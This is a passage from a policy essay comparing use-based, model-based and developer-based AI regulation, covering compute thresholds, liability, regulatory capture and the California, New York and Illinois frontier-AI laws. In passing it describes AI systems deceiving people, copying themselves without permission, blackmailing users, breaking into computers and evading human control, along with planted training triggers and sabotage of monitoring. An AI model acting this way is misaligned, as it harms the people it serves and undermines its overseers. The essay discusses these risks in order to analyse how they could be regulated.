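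a16z dislikes the same paperwork, so this objection does not defeat its position. Perault doubts that an impact assessment is likely to prevent fraud. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two approaches that people call use-based regulation. One is punishing illegal uses after they happen, which Ball calls the basis of sound governance for any technology. The other is requiring every user to take precautions in advance, which spreads costs through the whole economy. HB 1709 and Colorado's 2024 Act both take the second approach.

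Narrower drafting removes some of the excess. Colorado's replacement law drops the impact assessments, excludes calculators, databases and antivirus software, and applies only to systems that use personal data. A chatbot that drafts a job description without any applicant's data would seem to fall outside it. It is less clear whether the social media advertisement would, because the platform uses personal data to choose who sees it.

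A legislature or agency can also forbid a single practice. The favourite example in *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* is the American ban on fake product reviews. The Federal Trade Commission pursues those who post or sell such reviews, not the makers of AI models. A restaurant owner who never fakes a review has no forms to fill in. But each ban covers only one known abuse, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can foresee the uses of a technology that may make entirely new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity possible.

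### Rules on behaviour

A behaviour rule applies whatever the user wanted, so legislators don't have to list uses. Legislatures have already passed some for chatbots. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are built to hold humanlike conversations over time. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator has to tell users that it is AI. Colorado has passed its own chatbot law, HB 26-1263, and its attorney general is writing the rules for it alongside those for SB 26-189. Even a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would require providers to tell minors that a chatbot is neither a human nor a licensed professional.

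Proposals for international "red lines" go further and would forbid AI systems from impersonating people, copying themselves without permission or breaking into computers. Outsiders can detect violations of some of these bans more easily than others, which affects how much a regulator has to rely on the company.

Anyone can check compliance with a disclosure rule by asking the chatbot whether it is human. If an AI system breaks into someone's computer, it leaves traces there, and the victim has good reason to report it. But if a system copies itself from one of a large company's machines to another, perhaps only that company's engineers will know. To enforce a ban on such copying, a regulator needs access to the company's records and staff, and so depends on the company much as the supervisor of a single named firm does. A rule that applies to everyone can therefore still leave its enforcer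 dealing mainly with the three or four companies whose systems could break it.

A proposal in Fortune (2026) would deepen this relationship. It compares AI systems with drivers and doctors, and recommends evaluating the systems continuously in real use instead of certifying them once before release, since nobody can test a system in advance with tools that don't exist yet. This is sensible for safety, but an official who evaluates a giant company's systems year after year may grow dependent on that company.

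### Dangers that arise before any use

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that some of the worst risks arise in training. If training produces a model that deceives people, a hospital that buys it can't detect or correct this. It also makes little sense to put duties on users when the danger is that an AI system might blackmail them.

Events in 2026 strengthened the objection. AI companies ran badly designed experiments that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that these attacks took place during research and testing, before the companies had released the models. The attacks did not involve misuse by customers, and a law on AI in hiring, lending or medicine would not have covered them.

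A ban on unauthorised access would have, provided it covered whoever was running the system, in a laboratory or elsewhere. Behaviour rules therefore answer this objection better than use-based rules do. But they still leave the developer to work out how to comply, and officials may learn of a failure only when a victim complains. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the research procedures themselves, which is incompatible with a16z's slogan.

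Timing matters for misuse as well. Ball imagines AI agents that carry out 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police would have to pursue each fraud separately, and the developer would have little or no duty to act, even though one change to the model might have stopped most of them. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* extends the complaint to models that developers use only inside their own companies, which product rules don't cover. Supporters of general rules answer that fear of a large damages award would make the developer act anyway, but whether it would depends on who has to pay.

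### Who is liable for what an AI system does

Dickinson argues that existing American law can answer most such questions. A manufacturer is responsible for defects and a user for careless use. Someone injured in a crash can sue the manufacturer if faulty software made the car's automatic braking fail, or the driver if he ignored a warning to take the wheel. Similarly, a company whose chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal may be liable for defamation if the company learns the claim is false and keeps publishing it.

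The difficult cases are those in which nobody can identify the mistake. Dickinson gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause might be the code, the training data or an unforeseeable interaction between several systems. Courts have a number of ways to handle this:

- They can leave the loss with the victim, if she can't prove that anyone was at fault.
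- They can presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it, and make the company prove otherwise. This doctrine helped plaintiffs whose Toyotas had suddenly accelerated, even though their expert could not find the precise software fault.
- They can impose strict liability, so that the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless.
- They can compare the system's record with others, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes. If people do three-quarters of all driving and cause four crashes per million miles, and automated cars do the rest and cause two, the weighted average is 3.5. A system that causes three would count as reasonable and one that causes four would not.

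Colorado's replacement law divides liability by fault when someone sues for discrimination under the state's other laws. If a rejected tenant wins $100,000 and the court finds the landlord 70 per cent at fault and the developer 30 per cent, the landlord owes $70,000 and the developer $30,000. Under the 2024 Act, each would have been liable for the whole sum, so the tenant could have collected all of it from the developer if the landlord had no money. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the developer is now liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. If the landlord had screened tenants with a tool made for sorting repair requests, its developer would owe nothing.

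This division suits software that does what a landlord sets it to do, but it is harder to apply to an agent that acts on vague instructions or for many users at once. Leicht argues that the more autonomous an agent becomes, the less sense it makes to blame its actions on anyone else. Strict liability would settle who pays, but Leicht doubts it would make systems safer, because developers can reduce only the risks they can predict.

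Liability also divides the supporters of use-based rules. It answers the objection about training only if developers have to pay for some of the harm their models do, and Howard fears this would leave the field to big companies. Ball proposes a compromise. Developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies licensed by the government, and in return victims could not sue them in tort over what customers did with their models. Several bodies would compete, so that no single one controlled the standard. But their income would come from developers who could switch to a competitor, so Ball's proposal needs safeguards against the bodies lowering their standards to attract business.

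Insurance can fill some of the gap. For accidents that are nobody's fault, Dickinson considers private insurance more efficient than a lawsuit, since many people already insure themselves against car crashes and medical bills. Developers' insurers could also charge careless developers more, which would reward precautions without a regulator. But to set prices they would need a record of past losses, which doesn't exist for the rarest and largest disasters. Neither an insurer nor a developer could pay for damage greater than everything it owns.

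### Whether the lobbying moves elsewhere

California's 2018 privacy law suggests that general rules are also vulnerable to capture. It regulated what businesses did with personal data, without naming any company. Legislators rushed it through to head off a stricter ballot measure that a property developer was funding. Dickinson recounts that they relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. The law had vague definitions and exceptions that suited the industry. Companies then commented on the detailed rules, paid for white papers and hired former officials to run their compliance departments.

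Dickinson admits that the law still meaningfully expanded people's rights and that everyone involved may have acted in good faith. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this would be weak capture at most. Even that claim depends on what the public wanted, and Californians never got to vote on the original proposal. The episode shows that industry can leave the conditions that trigger a law broad and try to shape its definitions instead.

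Something similar is happening in Colorado, where the attorney general has to decide what "materially influence" means. The office has asked for comments on a low and a high threshold. Under a low one, the landlord's software might be covered if he glanced at the score, while a high one might require the score to have been a major factor in his choice. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for a narrower test, at least twelve months to comply and a chance to correct mistakes before any penalty. Crenshaw acknowledges that the latest draft already includes changes responding to the Chamber's earlier comments.

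That proves influence but not capture, because some of the changes may have improved the rules. Opponents also took part. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, in asking for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing.

Broad rules also attract new lobbies. Ball expects doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies to try to limit AI that competes with them, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check its work. Leicht fears a patchwork in which each group wins protection from the harm it cares about and nobody argues for AI's benefits. These groups could limit one another's influence if they all had to argue over one statute. But they may never have to argue with one another if each deals with its own regulator, such as doctors with the medical regulator and banks with the financial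 one.

A broad rule also does not stop one company from having a large effect. xAI challenged Colorado's law in court and obtained a delay that benefits every business in the state, including those that spent nothing, which is consistent with Olson's theory. The lawsuit was only one cause of the repeal. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the new law to several years of negotiation between supporters of stronger regulation and those worried about its cost.

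The best argument for a16z's version of the position is that relying on existing laws against fraud, negligence and discrimination gives lobbyists less new text to influence. They can still seek changes to who is liable under those laws. In its plan for Congress, a16z wants judges in negligence cases to consider whether a defendant followed the best practices for a company of its size. A start-up would then not have to match a large company's precautions, but someone injured by the start-up's model would have a weaker claim than someone injured in the same way by the large company's model.

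## The case for rules on models and their capabilities

People who want the law to apply to models argue that any company that builds a dangerous model should meet the same duties, because a start-up's model can hurt someone just as badly as a large company's can. A model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon would be equally dangerous whether its developer had 30 employees or 30,000. Supporters also don't want to wait to see how people use such a model, because by then it may be running on thousands of computers.

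President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 put this position into legal language by covering models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the order's three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, finding software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

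Nobody can tell whether a model fits a description like that without testing it. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, the order therefore applied the reporting duties to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but California and New York have since put the 10²⁶ figure into their own laws.

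### Why legislators count operations

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, gives six reasons for using training compute to decide which models to regulate. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and no developer can build a leading model without a large amount of it. It is also an objective measure that developers can estimate before training and outsiders can verify afterwards. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms without the need for a special exemption.

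A numerical threshold also gives companies less to bargain over. An official can't privately redefine 10²⁶ operations for one developer, as she might redefine "incident". Most of the lobbying has to happen earlier, over where legislators set the threshold and which operations count towards it.

The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ is a tenth of Biden's interim threshold and less rigid. The AI Act presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities", but regulators can apply the same rules to models below it, and the European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve. Under Biden's interim rule, general-purpose models below the threshold had no reporting duties.

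If training compute keeps growing at its recent pace, a threshold that only the most advanced models cross will cover many unexceptional ones a few years later. The compute used to train notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, which means it multiplied by ten every 17 to 20 months. The technology investor David Sacks raised this concern in October 2026 about a draft bill that set a 10²⁵ threshold and that he said Anthropic had written. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected it to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

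### Why compute became a weaker guide to danger

Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. Compute predicts fairly well how many errors a language model will make in guessing text, but it is much worse at predicting which skills the model will have. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, and the ability then appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10²² training operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from how people score the tests. But if the ability to design a dangerous virus appeared that suddenly, nobody would know in advance where to set the compute threshold.

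Better algorithms also lower the compute that a given capability needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives one estimate that they improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training compute would. At that rate, the compute needed halves every nine months and falls to a tenth in about 30 months, so a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in mid-2024 would take about 10²⁵ by the end of 2026. After a couple of years, one would therefore expect to see start-ups like the one in the earlier example, whose model nearly matches the giant's on far less compute.

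Reinforcement learning makes it unclear what to count as training compute. A model first learns from a huge body of text, which is called pre-training. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Developers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates include only the final pre-training run. Suppose the giant uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The model is below the 10²⁶ threshold if only pre-training counts, but above it, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, if both stages count, as they do under the EU's wording. A company that wanted to escape the law could therefore lobby to change what counts without changing the threshold.

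Newer models can also reason at length before they answer, which takes computation beyond that used in training. A model that fails to find a software flaw in ten seconds may find it in ten hours, or on the thousandth attempt, though its training compute is the same. So a model's danger depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend on running it, which the developer can't know when working out whether the law applies.

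A small developer can save compute by training its model on a larger model's answers. The EU's definition of training compute includes the computation used to generate those answers, but doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the model that generated them. The small developer's model could therefore gain some of the larger model's capabilities while staying below the threshold.

Developers may also change their methods, or their bookkeeping, to avoid the law. The policy researchers Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, compare this to an American rule that makes banks report transactions above $10,000. Many people and businesses responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones.

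Few supporters of compute thresholds deny these faults. *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, like Bommasani and colleagues, recommends using a threshold only as a first filter and updating it regularly. On that view, the errors are tolerable if the scrutiny that follows is cheap and someone can add the models the filter misses. The errors matter much more if crossing the threshold immediately triggers expensive duties.

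### How California redrew the line in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, went through two definitions that dealt with these faults in opposite ways. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained at that scale in 2024. The second test might well have covered the start-up's efficient model.

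Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance test and added a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to take more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing "as reasonably assessed by the developer". This excluded the start-up's model from the beginning. The giant's model was still covered at first, because training at that scale already cost more than $100 million. But if the price later fell to $90 million, the law would no longer cover the same model, however dangerous it was.

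The final version also covered companies that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to adapt an existing covered model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but changing the dollar figures would have required a new statute.

Outside pressure plainly influenced this trigger, but the amendment helped developers of cheap, efficient models most. That doesn't fit the usual account of large companies using a safety law against small ones. The change would count as capture only if the lost coverage harmed the public, and nobody can check that against experience because the bill was vetoed.

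### Who tests a model, when, and against what standard

A capability trigger avoids the first of the two weak links because it depends on tests of the model itself. The developer is the obvious candidate to run those tests, since it has the model, the computers and the engineers. Toner and Fist worried about developers "grading their own homework", and wanted the government to build its own expertise, especially on cyberattacks and nuclear technology. Independent auditors could also do the testing.

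It is hard to decide when to test a model. A test just before release misses models that companies use only internally. The cyberattacks of 2026 took place during research and testing, so even a test before internal use could come too late if it isn't properly contained. Models also need to be tested again after release, because developers keep improving them and users connect them to new tools.

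Someone also has to choose the standard. The law could require a fixed result, such as finding seven of ten hidden flaws in a piece of software. Developers would know what the law required, but the test would go out of date, and a company could adjust its model to find only six. A general phrase such as "serious risk" lasts longer but leaves more to the official's judgement, which each company can try to influence in private. *Legal Considerations* suggests that precise criteria may belong in agency rules, since agencies can update them faster than legislatures can amend statutes. That is sensible, but it means the most valuable details are decided where fewer journalists and voters are watching.

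In 2023 Toner and Fist thought it was too early to write particular tests into law, because experts had not agreed on which to use. They proposed that developers should first report the tests they already ran, and that officials should turn these into requirements over time. The largest developers would probably run most of those tests, so their in-house methods could become legal requirements for every developer. Toner and Fist did name capture by powerful incumbents as a risk. Their own workshops also show how hard it is to do without the companies' expertise. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors, and Toner was then an unpaid board member of OpenAI's non-profit.

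### The incentive not to look

If a law applies only to models with a dangerous capability, a developer that never tests for the capability may never come under the law. Suppose the start-up would have to spend the usual $2 million a year on monitoring if a test showed that its model had the capability. If it thinks the chance of that is 40 per cent, testing has an expected cost of $800,000 a year, plus the price of the test, while not testing costs nothing. A more cautious developer might run a weak test, giving the model one attempt and no useful tools, and record that it failed.

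Developers have commercial reasons to measure some capabilities even if no rule requires it. Customers pay for help finding software flaws, so a company will want to know how good its model is at this and may advertise the result. There is no legitimate market for help with biological weapons, so developers are most tempted not to measure the capabilities that could do the most harm.

The usual reply is to make testing compulsory and have someone other than the developer do it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter asking the US Senate for audits that were "both mandatory and conducted independently", against standards set by the government. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have given the testing to the Department of Energy. According to ObjectSecurity, a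 security company, a developer that released a covered model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, which would use up the start-up's annual revenue in ten days.

A law can also hold developers to what they ought to have known. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 relied on the performance people could reasonably expect of a model, so a developer could not have escaped the law by refusing to measure that performance. But a court might have to decide years later, after the harm, what people could reasonably have expected.

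Compulsory testing answers the objection only for developers who must be tested, and legislators still need a rule for choosing them. The 2025 Senate bill was aimed at high-compute models, so the start-up's model would again fall below the compute threshold, and nobody would test it or find the capability. Testing every model would cover it, along with thousands of harmless ones from students and hobbyists. The EU lets a scientific panel raise an alert about a model below the threshold, which looks more practical. But this depends on outsiders noticing the model, and they may not until it is on sale.

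### Registration, compulsory tests and licences

Legislators also have to decide which requirements apply to a covered model. Registration, compulsory testing and licensing give officials progressively more power over the model, and give companies different reasons to influence those officials.

| | What the developer must do | What officials decide | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | File information about the model | Whether the filing is complete | The developer can sell the model |
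| Compulsory testing | Submit the model to a test | What the test contains and who runs it | It depends on the statute |
| Licensing | Obtain approval | Whether the developer may release the model | The model stays off the market |

Toner and Fist preferred to start with a registry. Developers would report a model's training compute, test results and safety practices, and nobody could legally sell or use an unregistered model. They compared this to the way American companies register with a state before doing business there. A company would gain little by influencing an official who only checks forms. It would have more reason to lobby over what the registry keeps secret. Some filings would contain trade secrets or details useful to hackers, but outsiders would find it hard to criticise a registry that kept everything secret. Registration can also become licensing in practice if officials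 gain the power to reject or delay filings.

If testing is compulsory, companies have the most to gain from influencing what the test covers and who carries it out. Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, argues in a statement collected by Capitol Releases for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who would be accountable for real-world outcomes. Developers can look for a lenient verifier in such a market, as they can with the competing private inspectors in Ball's proposal. A regulator could reduce this danger by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund.

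Licensing offers the most to anyone who can influence it, because a model can earn nothing without an official's approval. Delay matters as much as refusal. If a review takes six months, a large company can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. The delay would protect the large company even if it had never spoken to the regulator, and would give it a reason to support every new test. Officials might also be slow because they would be blamed for approving a dangerous model but very little for holding up a safe one.

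Licensing appeals on safety grounds because it lets officials block a model's release. A registry might tell them about a dangerous model a week before its release but give them no power to stop it. Supporters of licensing can reasonably argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies some entrenchment of established companies. The amount of entrenchment depends on how many harmless models also have to wait for approval.

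Licensing lost support for a while. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how early interest, including from OpenAI, gave way to laws that only require developers to write and publish safety frameworks. The 2025 Senate bill, as posted on congress.wiki, would have taken a middle course, starting with testing and then requiring a plan for permanent oversight that drew on the results and included recommendations on licensing. This order gives legislators evidence before they create a licence, but it also gives the companies in the testing programme a head start in shaping what the licence will require.

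### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Licensing returned to Congress on 3 December 2026, when Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer of advanced AI needs approval before releasing a model. They add that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would test the models, as they would under the rival FRONTIER Act.

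In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff wrote that putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions, and that the law should require it of every AI company. In the same passage, Schiff welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation. Their support is a reason to watch the details, especially who appoints the monitors and whether a developer can replace one it dislikes, though it is not evidence of capture.

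The SAFE AI Act would have the government test AI models itself. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties.

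Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors also want civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. That freedom gives some protection against capture, because a company that weakened the federal standard could still face stronger state laws.

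Evaluators working inside the company are probably the best way to counter its incentive not to look for capabilities it would rather not know about. They can test for those capabilities themselves instead of relying on the developer's reports. But after years inside one company, they could become dependent on it. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce that dependence, and an evaluator who had seen three developers' methods could tell when a fourth was making excuses.

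Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. The delay would also give developers a long time to influence the standards while officials write them.

### When a model licence is really a company licence

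The MONITOR Act would license models, but if only four companies can build a model that needs a licence, the same four will apply repeatedly and officials will get to know them well. Each company could also gain enough from a weaker rule to make lobbying alone worthwhile, as in the earlier example of four equal companies.

The risk of capture depends on what officials examine as well as on how many companies apply. Officials can find out whether a model can design a virus by examining the model, but they have to examine the company to judge whether thieves could steal the model or whether enough people supervise it. The draft SAFE AI Act goes well beyond the finished model. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this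 would in effect allow the Center to ban fully automated AI research. Once officials have approved a company's security and staffing, its next model may need only a short review, while a newcomer would have to go through the full process.

A licence covers only the model if a large AI company can sell the model to a rival and the rival can keep running it under the same licence. If the rival first has to prove that its own security is good enough, officials are licensing companies too. They may be right to, because a model that can find thousands of software flaws is more dangerous in the hands of a company that can't guard it. But then the danger depends partly on the company, which contradicts the starting premise of the case for model rules.

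The number of applicants may grow. If better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous capability needs, dozens of firms could have models with that capability within a few years. A licence triggered by compute would miss most of them. If capability were the trigger instead, they would all need a licence, and firms the size of the start-up would have to go through a procedure that officials had worked out with four very large companies.

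## The case for rules on large developers as a class

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude in their 2025 paper that if officials have to examine a company to judge whether its model is safe, the law could simply cover the company. They want frontier AI laws to apply to the few businesses that build the most advanced systems, and to address the risks of everything those businesses do. They would keep some rules on models and uses, and they describe their proposal as exploratory.

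### Banks and medicines

American law regulates medicines mainly as individual products, but it regulates banks largely as companies. Each drug has to meet its own requirements, and once a batch of pills has left the factory, little that the company does can make them more dangerous. A safe financial product can later become risky because something goes wrong elsewhere in the bank, so regulators watch the whole institution and often set stricter rules for larger banks.

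Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than drug development. A hospital that uses a large developer's model depends on what that developer does every day. The developer may update the model overnight, or hackers may find a new way around its safeguards. Someone may also have planted text in the training data that makes the model malfunction when it receives a certain signal. A test in January therefore doesn't show that the model is safe in June. Developers also change their methods from year to year, whereas drug development changes slowly.

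The comparison works less well for models that anyone can download. A developer can't update or recall the copies after publishing such a model, so in this respect the model is more like a pill.

### Risks that a test of one model would miss

Some dangers come from how a company runs itself. Suppose a large developer discovers a training method that makes models far more capable, but guards it badly, and a foreign government steals the method and builds a dangerous model. This could happen even if the developer's own models passed every safety test. The developer might also hire an engineer without proper checks, and the engineer might sabotage the software that monitors its systems.

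Internal use creates other risks. If a developer lets an unreleased model trade on the financial markets, the danger depends partly on the model and partly on the staff and other systems that work with it. Two models can also be dangerous in combination, for example if one is a very capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. A rule applied to each model separately might not cover what they can do together.

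The cyberattacks of 2026 support this part of the argument because they began inside the companies. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a federal bill to include rules on containing AI models.

Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. If a law requires a safety report for every new model, a large developer can argue that its latest version is only an adjustment. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the developer report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it is training, storing or offering, and report major decisions in between. The developer could still argue about what counts as major, but it couldn't avoid the regular report by keeping the same model name.

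### Spending or revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work aimed at general-purpose models that can match or surpass typical human thinking across many kinds of task counts, so a bank that spent $2 billion on fraud-detection software would not be covered.

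The figure is only an illustration. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on computation, or add a test based on the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Legislators without a technical background can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

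Andreessen Horowitz would rather not have AI development regulated at all, but it prefers revenue thresholds if a law has to separate large companies from small ones. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) explain why the firm objects to thresholds based on training cost. If one developer spends $10 million refining a model that cost another developer $40 million, it is unclear whether the refined model should count as costing $10 million or $50 million. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run for a small model DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama cost under $1,000, while all the research behind it cost closer to $1 billion.

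Revenue avoids this problem, and a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. A company's total yearly spending on research mostly avoids it too, because nobody has to divide the money between models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger, unlike a revenue threshold, would cover a start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors, spends $1.5 billion a year on training and hasn't sold anything. Appenzeller and Perault would see the start-up's exemption under a revenue threshold as an advantage, since it needs its money to compete. But if the serious risks arise during training and internal use, they exist before the company makes its first sale.

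The level of a revenue threshold matters as much as the choice of revenue as the measure. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal that exempted only developers earning less than about $5 million, because it would cover many start-ups. They are more favourable to a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion. That threshold would exempt even the giant in the earlier example, which earns $10 billion a year.

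### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have enacted laws that combine a test of the model with a test of the company. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a "frontier developer" at 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and for a "large frontier developer" at $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training such a model. Reinforcement learning counts towards the operations, and the revenue of affiliates counts towards the $500 million. New York's definitions are the same on these points. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois's SB 315 also combines computing power with a $500 million revenue threshold.

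Besides reporting incidents, every frontier developer in California has to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect models from theft and manage internal use. They have to review the framework every year and publish a reason for any material change within 30 days. They also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

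Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested this kind of mixture as a possible step towards a law with a purely company-based trigger. The main differences between the three states are in timing and enforcement:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
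| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |

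The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the fines from Carahsoft's *SLED Policy IL AI Safety Measures Act*. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the Act, also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must renew the statement at least every two years. If a developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the developer.

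### Companies that write their own standards

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, supports starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that the companies write many of the standards they have to meet.

A large developer in California can be fined for breaking its own framework. The attorney general can check whether a developer kept a promise to have two outside teams test every model for four weeks, but has much less to enforce if the developer promised only "appropriate" testing. This gives companies a reason to be vague, although customers and journalists may criticise them for it. New York makes vagueness slightly harder by asking developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies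 Illinois's annual independent audit as a notable difference from the other two laws. An auditor could ask a developer what "appropriate" testing meant in practice.

Fines may do little to change the calculation. A $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The damage to its reputation may matter more.

A law for a whole class can also allow separate arrangements for individual companies. California lets a large developer replace the three-month schedule for internal-risk summaries with another "reasonable" schedule that it chooses. New York also allows a different schedule, but only if the regulator agrees. Either provision could help a company with an unusual research cycle. But if each company has its own timetable, it is harder for the regulator to compare companies.

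### How lobbying changed the California law

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 so that the bill would not overburden start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million. The committee's analysis of the final version, *SB 53* (2025), lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

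The changes helped different companies. Raising the revenue threshold removed the heavier duties from developers that earned between $100 million and $500 million, but did not directly help the giant. Dropping audits and reducing fines helped the giant as well. The industry was also divided over the bill, which Anthropic supported and two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed.

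This is good evidence of influence, but Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires evidence that the public lost something. Illinois's audits may provide some. If they uncover serious problems that developers had not disclosed, California's decision to drop audits will look like a loss to the public, but it will look reasonable if they produce only expensive paperwork.

Concessions in one state can spread to others. New York's original bill had no revenue test. It covered models that exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million in computation to train. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version adopted California's scope. A threshold that California raised to satisfy opponents now helps determine who is covered in California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine considers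 the three laws a de facto national standard. However, Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped.

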